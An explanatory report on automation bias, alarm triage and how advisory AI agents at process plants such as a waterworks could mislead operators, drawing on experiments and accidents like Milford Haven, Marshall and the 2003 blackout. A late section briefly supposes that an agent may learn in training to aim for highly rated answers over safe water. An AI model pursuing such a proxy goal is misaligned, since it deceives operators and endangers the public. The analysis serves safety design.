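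Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the trials the researchers counted, including those with correct advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

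Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' lessons on AI and decision-making may explain the gap, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for this difference. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

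### Experts doing their own work

Many of the experiments that found high rates of automation bias used people who had no reason to care whether their answers were right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, the participants were experts doing a task from their own work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so it makes sense for them to accept the AI's answer. When experts did show bias on a realistic task, it was much weaker.

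This is a good reason not to apply the 65% from the student pilots directly to a refinery, but it doesn't prove that experts are safe. The survey covers few studies, and its counts are rough, since the subgroups of studies with bias add up to ten instead of nine. The radiologists were experts doing something very close to their daily work, and wrong suggestions still misled them badly. Professionals may resist bad advice when they can check it at a glance, but much less when the evidence is ambiguous, as a mammogram often is.

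An operator's situation has features of both the pathologists' and the students'. The waterworks operator knows the plant, does this for a living and would be held responsible for bad water. But at ten past three the operator may be alone in the control room, the dosing pump is in another building, and taking a sample means leaving the screens. For ordinary alarms, the rate seems likely to be nearer the pathologists' than the students'. For a rare fault that looks like a familiar one, there is no good basis for an estimate.

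It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI and for others as coming from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. An operator might believe a wrong explanation from a senior colleague just as readily, but unlike an agent, the colleague isn't there every night to comment on every alarm.

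### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In the aircraft experiment this was much more common than following bad advice. The public kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 45.1% of the counted trials, and the cadets did so in 44.4%. The cadets' training seems to have made them harder to mislead but no more likely to accept correct advice. Participants who kept a wrong answer may have distrusted the AI or been confident in their first answer, and the experiment could not separate the two.

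A trial with 50 physicians suggests the same problem in a more demanding task. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it could have given better answers than they did. Because newer models are stronger, the gap between the answers an assistant can give and the ones its user accepts could be wider.

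People and AI often do better together when the person can easily check the AI's suggestions. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found at least one growth in 54.8% of patients when AI marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. They only had to look at the marked spot to see whether the AI was right. These trials are much larger and better controlled than the experiments that found harm. But Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so the difference in quality doesn't show that harm is rare.

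Following an agent can therefore be reasonable even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the operator alone explains 80 of every 100 alarms correctly and the agent explains 95. An operator who always accepts the agent's explanation makes 5 mistakes instead of 20. Whether this makes the plant safer depends on how serious the mistakes are. The plant could be less safe if the operator's 20 mistakes mostly led to an unnecessary trip to clean an analyser, but the agent's 5 include misexplaining an alarm on the night the dosing pump lost its supply.

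### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 lay people who judged defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the supposed AI contradicted the witnesses. Among the people who judged first, 66.2% got this case right before they saw the AI's assessment, but 43.2% did once they had seen it and could confirm or change it. In the group that saw the AI's assessment first, 34.2% got the case right. The difference of nine percentage points between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

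Most of the damage came after people had already reached the right answer. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's verdict outright, and most of the others who went wrong moved to a "medium" probability of guilt. An operator might similarly decide to wait and see, which is risky during a chlorine alarm.

Agudo and colleagues also cite two experiments, one on choosing healthier food and one on pre-trial risk, in which people who judged first did better than people who saw the advice first. Judging first probably helps, but how much is uncertain. At the waterworks, the operator could pick a likely cause from a short list before the agent's explanation appears. This would take a few seconds for one alarm but would be impractical during dozens. The plant could also record how often operators abandon a correct diagnosis, which few plants can do now.

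### Explanations

Explaining an AI's recommendations may not help people catch its mistakes, though designers often hope it will. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

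*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in which automation showed people its inner workings, with more encouraging results. When people had to respond to the automation's proposals or supervise it, this transparency generally improved their performance and situation awareness without adding mental workload. The results varied with the task and the display. About half of the experiments were military, many of them about controlling drones, and only one was nuclear.

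These findings may conflict less than they appear to. In many of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the display showed what the automation was doing, what information it was using and what it expected to happen next. A person can check those details against what is actually happening. A written argument for a conclusion is harder to test, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation added after the fact can raise trust without helping anyone tell correct conclusions from incorrect ones. At the waterworks, a plot of the two earlier dips beside tonight's dip, with the pump's supply pressure underneath, would probably help the operator more than a fluent paragraph about fouling.

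### Training and accountability

Training works better when people experience the automation failing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed some participants a few wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that the aid could be wrong. The group that had seen failures checked the aid's later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, but their checking was still incomplete, and seeing failures did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with pairs and individuals, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because omission errors occur when the automation gives no message for a person to question.

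General education about AI looks weaker. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them then received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. The course was not enough to protect them, but the trial cannot show whether it helped a little, because everyone had taken it.

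A plant could copy the more promising kind of training by occasionally giving operators a wrong explanation on a simulator and showing them afterwards what they could have checked. Doing this on the live plant would be dangerous, since an operator might act on the wrong explanation.

Accountability has also reduced errors in the laboratory. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors, which the researchers traced to more careful checking. The effect seems to depend on what people feel answerable for, so an operator who expects questions about response times may well check less.

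Making people formally responsible for a decision may do little by itself to stop them from deferring to a computer. Prison officials in Catalonia have the final say on a computer's predictions of reoffending, but Agudo and colleagues report that they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the inmates whom the system rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Some of the officials' agreement is presumably justified, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of it is. Their interface has buttons to confirm or change the prediction, but doesn't require them to enter a judgement of their own.

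Of these remedies, practice with real failures and accountability for accuracy have the most direct support, but that support comes from small laboratory experiments, mostly with students. None of the experiments followed people long enough to show whether the effect lasts through a year of mostly correct advice.

### The loss of manual skill

An operator who has relied on an agent for a year may also be less able to work without it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on process plants, describes how automation leaves people to take over when something unusual happens but removes the daily practice that would prepare them. Operators who leave diagnosis to an agent lose practice in the same way, even if they still carry out every control action.

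The best recent evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Sánchez describes how researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed in the three months before their centres introduced AI with those they performed in the three months after, both sets without AI. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the season may explain some of the drop, but a fall of about a fifth within months is large enough to take seriously.

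People who are still learning face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. Similarly, a new operator who has always had the agent's explanation beside each alarm could look competent for years without having learned to interpret alarms unaided.

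Skill loss also makes it harder to switch a read-only agent off. The pumps would keep running, but the night operator might take longer to work out why the chlorine is low than they would have before the plant installed the agent. Plants can limit the loss by scheduling shifts without the agent or by having operators diagnose faults on a simulator. Airlines have long made pilots practise manual flying for a similar reason. Nobody has yet established how much practice operators need to stay good at diagnosing faults, so a utility would benefit from timing its operators as they diagnose a few faults unaided before it adopts an agent, and repeating the test each year.

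## How the choice, ranking and wording of alerts change what operators do

Operators can accept or reject advice only about problems they have noticed. An agent that sorts alarms affects what they notice by putting some alarms at the top of a list, merging others and leaving some out. An operator can therefore make sensible decisions about everything on the screen and still miss an important alarm.

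### How an alarm system should work

An alarm draws an operator's attention to a problem that needs action. A message that a pump has started on schedule needs no action, so it should not be an alarm. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, describes the usual sequence. When a measurement crosses a limit, a buzzer sounds and an indicator flashes. The operator acknowledges the alarm, which silences the buzzer, and the indicator stays lit until the measurement returns to normal.

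Engineers choose a plant's alarms through rationalisation. A team from several disciplines reviews each possible alarm, records why the plant needs it and gives it a priority. Any later change needs formal approval.

The guide takes its limits on alarm load from ISA-18.2, a US standard, and from the third edition of EEMUA 191, published by a British association of equipment users (the current edition is the fourth, *Alarm Systems*, 2024). In steady running, each operator should get about one new alarm every ten minutes, because it takes roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. Two every ten minutes is already more than an operator should get. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives that rate, 12 an hour, as the most an operator can manage over a long period.

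An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since operators learn little from a high priority if half the alarms have it.

These limits come largely from the experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them, and smaller plants may need different ones. They measure how much work alarms create, but not whether operators get the right alarms, so a plant could meet every limit by hiding alarms that its operators need.

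### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Pumps had kept sending liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms. Split equally, that was about 125 each every ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate that counts as an alarm flood. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also attributes the accident partly to poor maintenance, an unassessed change to the plant, screens that gave no overview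 of the process, and attempts to keep a unit running that should have been shut down.

An agent that reduced those 275 alarms to a few lines would have saved the operators a lot of reading. But it would have had the same false information about the valve, so it could easily have left the real cause out of its summary. The operators' best clue was that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. Fewer alarms might have given them time to notice this, if the agent didn't hide the flow and level readings that showed it.

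### What an alert-triage agent decides

Alert triage means sorting alarms so an operator can handle the important ones first. Suppose a dip in the power supply sets off 30 alarms at the waterworks in five minutes. The agent reads them all and shows the night operator three lines.

The agent has left 27 alarms off its list. Most of them follow from the power dip and will clear on their own, but one reports a low level in the tank that feeds the dosing pump, which has been leaking since midnight. An operator who works only from the agent's list will miss that alarm, which is an omission error. A read-only agent cannot switch off an alarm in SCADA, but leaving it off the list has the same effect if nobody is looking at the SCADA list. Conventional alarm systems also let operators hide, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm, but the operator makes that decision and the alarm usually comes back after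 a set time. An alarm that the agent leaves out has neither protection unless engineers add them.

Ranking keeps every alarm on the list but can cause a similar error. If each problem takes ten minutes to deal with, the operator reaches the fourth after half an hour. An agent that ranks alarms by how often they have preceded trouble tends to put rare faults near the bottom, because the historian contains few examples of them.

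Grouping is probably the most useful of these choices during an alarm flood. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, poor planning commonly results in alarms for both causes and their effects, all with similar priority. Merging them lets the operator deal with one power dip instead of 26 separate faults. But the agent may put the leaking tank in the same group because its alarm arrived in the same minute. An operator who sees the power come back will then assume that the tank is fine too.

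The agent can also name a cause, such as "power dip, no action needed". If the cause is wrong, the operator may make a commission error, such as resetting a pump that has nothing to pump. Even a correct cause can lead the operator to narrow the search too early, as the computer's proposed route did for the pilots in the rerouting experiment.

Finally, the agent can state how confident it is. The operator may skip a check if the figure is high, or ignore a real fault if it is low. Engineers would normally review and record each of these choices during alarm rationalisation. The agent makes them in seconds, and may make them differently after its maker updates the model.

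### How many alerts are real

An agent that alerts operators to possible faults needs a threshold, the amount of evidence at which it speaks up. A low threshold catches more faults but causes more false alerts. How many of the alerts are real also depends on how common faults are:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of time intervals that contain a fault, d is the share of faults the agent detects, and f is the share of normal intervals in which it raises a false alert.

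Suppose the agent checks the dosing system every ten minutes and one interval in 1,000 contains a fault, which is about one fault a week. The agent detects 95% of faults and raises a false alert in 2% of normal intervals. Only about 4.5% of its alerts are real, because there are 999 normal intervals for each one with a fault, and 2% of those produce about 20 false alerts. The table compares this alert threshold with a stricter one over 100,000 intervals, or nearly two years.

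| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alerts | 1,998 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 29% |

Raising the alert threshold cuts the operator's false alerts from about three a day to about two a week, but the agent then misses four times as many faults.

If an agent watched 100 systems at the lower threshold, false alerts alone would average two every ten minutes, the most an operator can manage over a long period. At the stricter threshold, they would average one every 50 minutes.

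The stricter threshold misses 15 more faults and avoids about 1,800 false alerts. If the operator responds to every alert, the stricter threshold is better only when a missed fault does less harm than about 120 wasted checks. That may be true of a worn bearing but is unlikely to be true of under-treated drinking water. Whoever sets the threshold makes this choice for the operator. In a conventional alarm system, the threshold is usually a number that someone approved. In a language-model agent, it may be only an instruction to report "important" alarms, and nobody can tell without testing how many faults the agent will miss.

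### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

Operators don't respond to every alert. In 2001 Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished compliance, which is acting when a system gives a warning, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. An operator who goes to the dosing pump at every alert has high compliance, and one who stops looking at the chlorine trend because the agent hasn't sent an alert has high reliance. Meyer argued from experiments that the two can change separately.

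Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 people who flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for equipment failures. When an unreliable automated monitor gave many false alarms, people handled the equipment failures worse. When it missed many failures, they did worse on their other tasks, which is consistent with spending more time checking the equipment themselves. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't), while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms also did more harm overall. They interrupt people and are easy to remember, whereas many misses go unnoticed.

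Repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), students heard alarms while doing another task. They knew that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and about nine in ten responded to roughly that share. If the waterworks operator did the same, they would act on only about 4 of the 95 faults the agent detects with the lower threshold, but about 23 of the 80 it detects with the stricter one. The agent that detects fewer faults would then protect the town better. This extrapolates well beyond the rates in the experiment, and a real operator can look at the trend before deciding, but it shows why the detection rate alone is a poor way to choose an agent.

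Other evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people to find naval mines in sonar images. An automated aid marked possible mines, with false alarms in either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. The researchers adjusted its misses so that it was right in 83% of cases at both settings. Participants who didn't know about the change reported more mines when the aid gave more false alarms, which is the opposite of ignoring it. Participants the researchers told about the false-alarm rate behaved much the same at both settings and trusted the aid more.

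However, half of the images contained a mine, so about 79% of the aid's alerts were correct even at the higher setting. If only one image in 1,000 had contained a mine, about 0.4% of the same aid's alerts would have been correct. The experiment therefore shows that telling people how often an aid gives false alarms helps, but not how they behave when almost every alert is false. The aid also didn't improve participants' results. After practice, they were right 84% of the time without it and 81% to 82% with it.

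Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 automated collision warnings issued during real work at five US air traffic control centres. About 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers watch the aircraft on their own displays and often act before a warning sounds. Operators who keep watching the process may likewise keep responding to true alerts despite false ones, while those who see only the agent's list would have to judge each alert by how often the agent has been right.

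There is less evidence about reliance. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), people inflated a virtual balloon for small payments, which they lost if it burst. They took more risks when the aid advising them missed fewer dangers. This game is very different from running a water supply, but the result fits the general pattern that people take fewer precautions when they expect a warning.

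### Wording and stated confidence

Two accurate descriptions of the same risk can lead to different decisions. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), 72% of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die, only 22% chose it. The agent at the waterworks could write that the analyser is 90% likely to be fouled, or that there is a 10% chance that under-treated water is entering the mains. Both could describe the same estimate, but the second gives the operator a much clearer reason to take a sample.

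Stated confidence can help people decide when to check an aid's advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors fly a simulator in icing conditions with an automated aid that recommended how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its continuously updated confidence in each judgement. Those who saw the updates had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response. The study is unusually relevant because its participants were professionals working under time pressure. However, the benefit depended on the displayed confidence being informative, and a confidence figure that a language model writes into its answer may not match how often the model is right.

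Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedged language with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

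An agent that hedges everything would lose this benefit, because operators would learn to skip the hedges. The phrase "probably fouled" is useful only if the agent writes something different when the evidence is weaker. None of these experiments tested alarm messages in a working control room, so a plant would have to test different wordings on its own operators in a simulator.

### The Marshall pipeline spill

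The best-documented case of people explaining away a true alarm is an oil spill near Marshall, Michigan. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the spill almost minute by minute. The pipeline company Enbridge ran its Line 6B, which carries crude oil across Michigan, from a control room in Edmonton, Canada.

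On 25 July 2010, operators were shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour stop. At 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown, the pipe split open just downstream of the Marshall pumping station. Three alarms appeared almost at once. Within five minutes, the leak-detection software, which compares the amounts of oil entering and leaving the line, raised its most serious type of alarm.

An analyst whose job was to judge such alarms concluded that the cause was column separation, in which a vapour bubble forms in a pipe that is not completely full of oil. Column separation often happened during shutdowns and start-ups and could set off the same alarm. The alarm cleared within minutes, as these alarms do when the oil stops flowing. The operators took this as a sign that all was well, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

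The next shift took over at about 8 p.m. Enbridge did not require a written record of the handover, and the new shift lead and operator told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarms. At 9:25 p.m., a resident called the emergency services about a strong smell of gas or oil. Firefighters searched the area and found nothing.

At 4:04 a.m., the new operator restarted the line, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. A second analyst also blamed column separation. The company required operators to shut down the line if they could not restore a full column of oil within ten minutes. By 4:24, there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall, but the analyst and a shift lead told the operator to keep pumping. A colleague pointed to a draft procedure that allowed more time. The operator told the terminal at the far end that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of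 the two." Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator stopped the line at 5:03.

A shift lead then called the supervisor on duty, who said they could treat the alarms as a leak or as column separation. The analyst described the alarm as "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor told them to try again. The operator at the receiving terminal had already suggested a leak, but the analyst had dismissed this. The second restart began at 7:20 and lasted about half an hour, with more leak alarms and still almost no pressure.

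The day shift's operator looked back through the data and found the pressure drop from the evening before. A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipe. The manager thought it unnecessary because nobody had phoned about a leak, and was willing to allow a third start of the line. At 11:17 a.m., a worker from a local gas company called to report oil in a creek. Enbridge began closing valves within a minute.

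The leak had gone unrecognised for more than 17 hours. It released an estimated 843,444 gallons, 81% of it during the two restarts. Without them, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by the time of the report the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The NTSB attributed the rupture to cracks and corrosion that Enbridge had failed to repair. It attributed the long delay partly to poor training and to the staff's experience of many leak alarms with harmless causes. It also found that the analyst had in practice become the team's leader. The analyst's job was to judge whether an alarm was valid, but the analyst also supplied a cause and proposed a remedy. The operator, shift lead and supervisor, who had the authority to stop the line, didn't look for other explanations.

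The case did not involve AI, but the analyst, like a read-only agent, ran no pumps and affected the pipeline only through the people who did. Column separation was a reasonable first guess, as a fouled analyser is at the waterworks. It became dangerous because the staff kept using it to explain new evidence that contradicted it, including the missing oil.

The word "false" made this easier. If the software was unreliable during column separation, its alarm could not show whether there was a leak. "We can't tell whether it's leaking" would have been more accurate and given the supervisor a reason to look for other evidence. An agent's message should likewise distinguish an alarm that someone has disproved from one that they cannot interpret.

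An agent might also have helped at Marshall by showing the evening's pressure drop alongside the morning's missing oil, a connection that staff lost at the shift change. That would have depended on whether its designers had instructed it to look for evidence against its first explanation.

### The 2003 North American blackout

People misinterpreted the alarms at Marshall, but in the blackout of 14 August 2003 the main control room got no alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional coordinator, MISO, monitored it.

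MISO lost its main monitoring tool first. The tool, a state estimator, combines measurements with a model of the grid to work out the grid's condition. Other software uses the result to test what would overload if another line failed. At about 12:15 p.m., the tool began giving poor results because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off its automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, and corrected the status, but went to lunch without switching them back on. Staff noticed at about 2:40. The tool then failed again because its model didn't show that another line had gone out of service, and it wasn't fully working until 4:04.

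FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing an event. Operators received no more alarms, and nothing on their screens showed that the alarm system had stopped. The computer running the software failed at 2:41. Its backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the IT staff, who restarted the main computer by 3:08. They thought they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were working.

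Most of the underlying data was still correct. The operators could have found the changes by checking their displays one by one, but they had no reason to, because they took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was fine. At 2:32, a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Other callers, including staff at a nuclear plant, described signs of trouble.

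Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, each shifting more power onto the remaining lines. MISO received signals from the first line's circuit breakers, but its display showed them as breaker changes, not as the loss of a line. Its staff didn't discover the loss until they reviewed the records that evening.

At 3:42, a FirstEnergy operator finally told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working. By about 3:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way to prevent the blackout, and even that might have been too late. Nobody cut the demand, and at 4:06 another major line failed and the failures spread out of control.

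The task force also blames untrimmed trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, and the failed alarm system did not itself cause the lines to fail. The task force's modelling shows that the grid was within its operating limits just before the first of the three lines failed at 3:05. Without alarms, the operators therefore lost about 40 minutes in which they could have recognised the danger and acted.

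No AI was involved here either, but an alert-triage agent could fail in the same way. If it stalls, loses its connection to the model's host or stops receiving data, its empty list looks the same as it does when there are no alerts to show. Operators who rely on it are then worse off than if they had never had it, because they have stopped checking the displays that still work. An agent can also be left off by accident after maintenance, as MISO's tool was.

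MISO's breaker signals are a good argument for using software to interpret alarms. MISO had received the signals, but someone had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. An agent that reported plainly that a line was out would have given the staff a better chance of noticing the outage.

### Safeguards for alarm lists

A plant can keep the original alarms visible on a screen that doesn't depend on the agent. High-priority alarms should sound there even if the agent ranks them low. During an alarm flood, however, the original list may be too long to read, and operators who always use the agent's list may stop checking the original. The plant therefore needs to reduce unnecessary alarms before it adds an agent. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the few alarms that repeat most often, because fixing them removes much of the load for little effort.

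The separate screen should also show whether the agent is working. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure, although the task force points out that such systems can include one. A simple program outside the agent can send the agent a test alarm every few minutes and alert the operator if it doesn't appear on the agent's list. This tests more than whether the server is running, because the alarm has to travel the whole path from input to screen.

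Engineers also need a log of every alarm the agent hid, merged or moved down its list, with the time and the model version. Operators discover false alerts when they investigate them, but a missed fault may leave no trace in the agent's messages. To estimate how many faults the agent misses, engineers have to sample the hidden alarms and check what happened after each one. Hidden alarms should reappear after a fixed time if the condition persists, as shelved alarms do.

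An independent measurement lets the operator test the agent's explanation instead of judging how convincing it sounds. At Milford Haven, a flow meter beyond the outlet valve could have shown that nothing was passing through the valve. The waterworks could use an analyser further down the main, with its own power supply and a display that bypasses the agent. Independent measurements also matter in deliberate attacks, since Stuxnet showed operators false normal readings while it damaged equipment, a technique MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue calls manipulation of view.

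More data is not enough if people can keep explaining it away. The oil that never reached the terminal gave Enbridge's staff an independent check, and a rule should have stopped the first restart after ten minutes, but they set both aside. A plant can make such a rule harder to bypass by deciding beforehand what evidence is needed to override it and who must agree. At the waterworks, a rule could require the operator to treat a low chlorine reading as real unless a hand sample shows otherwise within ten minutes, regardless of the agent's assessment of the analyser.

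## Why an advisory agent might give harmful advice

Requiring a hand sample protects the town from a wrong explanation of the chlorine alarm, regardless of why the agent gave it. But the engineers need to know the cause to prevent another. The agent may have misjudged good information, or someone may have given it bad information. It may also have learned in training to aim for something other than safe water, such as answers that people rate highly. Any of these could lead the agent to report that the analyser is probably fouled and dosing needs no change, but each requires different checks.

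### Invented facts and missed connections

A language model writes text that is likely to fit what came before it. When it lacks a fact, it may invent a plausible one. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that models proposing recovery actions for process plants may invent component names, suggest actions that cannot work or ignore the limits of valves and pumps. An invented component is the easiest of these errors to catch, because ordinary software can look up every name in the plant's asset list. An invented event is harder to catch, because if the waterworks agent falsely wrote that a technician had cleaned the analyser on Thursday, the operator would have to check the maintenance log to discover the error.

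An agent can also connect real facts wrongly. AssetOpsBench tests AI agents on 467 industrial maintenance scenarios. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources or working out how pieces of equipment are related. Interpreting the chlorine alarm requires all three, because the agent has to count the earlier dips, match them with the contractor's note and work out which tank feeds the dosing pump.

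*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents complete this kind of work. Specialists wrote 99 tasks about equipment such as bearings, motors, aircraft engines and batteries, and the agents had 39 software tools for jobs such as estimating how long a machine will last. The best combination of agent and model, Anthropic's coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 80.8% of the tasks. Most failures came from calling the right tools in the wrong order. An agent would make this mistake if it scheduled a repair before estimating the machine's remaining life.

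Newer models would probably score higher, but the test leaves out the harder problem of recognising when they lack the means to answer. The specialists revised or dropped any task that their tools could not solve, so the agents never faced this problem. On a night shift, the most useful thing an agent could tell an operator may be that it cannot answer.

A good score on known cases may not carry over to new ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 13 teams improved how an agent carried out its plans. The organisers scored each entry on 11 public tasks and then on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar kinds of equipment. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.13, so a team's public score did not predict its hidden score. The team with the highest public score fell from 72.73%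 to 45.45% on the hidden tasks, equivalent to solving five of the 11 tasks instead of eight.

There were so few tasks and teams that chance could hide a moderate correlation, and every team had to use an old model, Llama 3 70B. The result is still a good reason for a utility to test an agent on alarms its vendor has never seen.

### When the plant changes

An agent that was accurate when installed can become less accurate as the plant changes. Suppose the waterworks has had 20 low chlorine readings a year, 18 from a fouled analyser and 2 from real dosing faults. An agent using this history would correctly put the chance that a low reading comes from fouling at 90%. The utility then buys a self-cleaning analyser that fouls a tenth as often. It can now expect 1.8 false low readings and 2 real faults a year, so the chance of fouling drops to about 47%. Until the historian has recorded enough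 new cases, the agent may keep writing "probably fouled" as confidently as before.

Tests on unfamiliar equipment suggest how large such a loss could be. Li and colleagues found that task completion fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when an agent had to apply bearing diagnosis to motors without preparation. Neubauer and colleagues report that extra training raised a language model's accuracy on a standard test of air handling faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model needed separate training for chillers and other equipment. A change of equipment class is more drastic than most changes at a waterworks, and neither result shows how quickly advice goes out of date in a plant that changes gradually.

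The company hosting the model may also update it without notice, as Vyas and colleagues point out in their tutorial. They recommend fixing the model version, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The update passes if an independent check still accepts the agent's proposals, even if the wording differs. At the waterworks, the set would need to include a night when the dosing pump really failed, since an agent that always diagnosed a fouled analyser would do well on a set made up mostly of those faults. Replaying old faults will not reveal that the plant has changed, so engineers also have to add recent cases.

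### A correct diagnosis followed by a bad action

An agent can know what has gone wrong and still recommend something harmful. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) told agents which fault had occurred in a simulated mixing plant. When the main pump was wearing out, GPT-4o-mini selected all the equipment it needed but often switched on the worn pump as well. Of the 184 pieces of equipment it activated in that scenario, 71 should have stayed off. The slightly newer GPT-4.1-mini did not make this mistake. Both are small, old models, so the error rate is out of date.

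*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives another example, from a simulated chemical plant. In one of its 20 fault scenarios, a leak opened in the drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of a distillation column. An agent running GPT-5 nano, also a small model, lowered the drum's target level, which made the plant draw liquid out faster. The plant shut itself down about 13 minutes after the leak began. If the agent had done nothing, the plant would have run for about 36 minutes.

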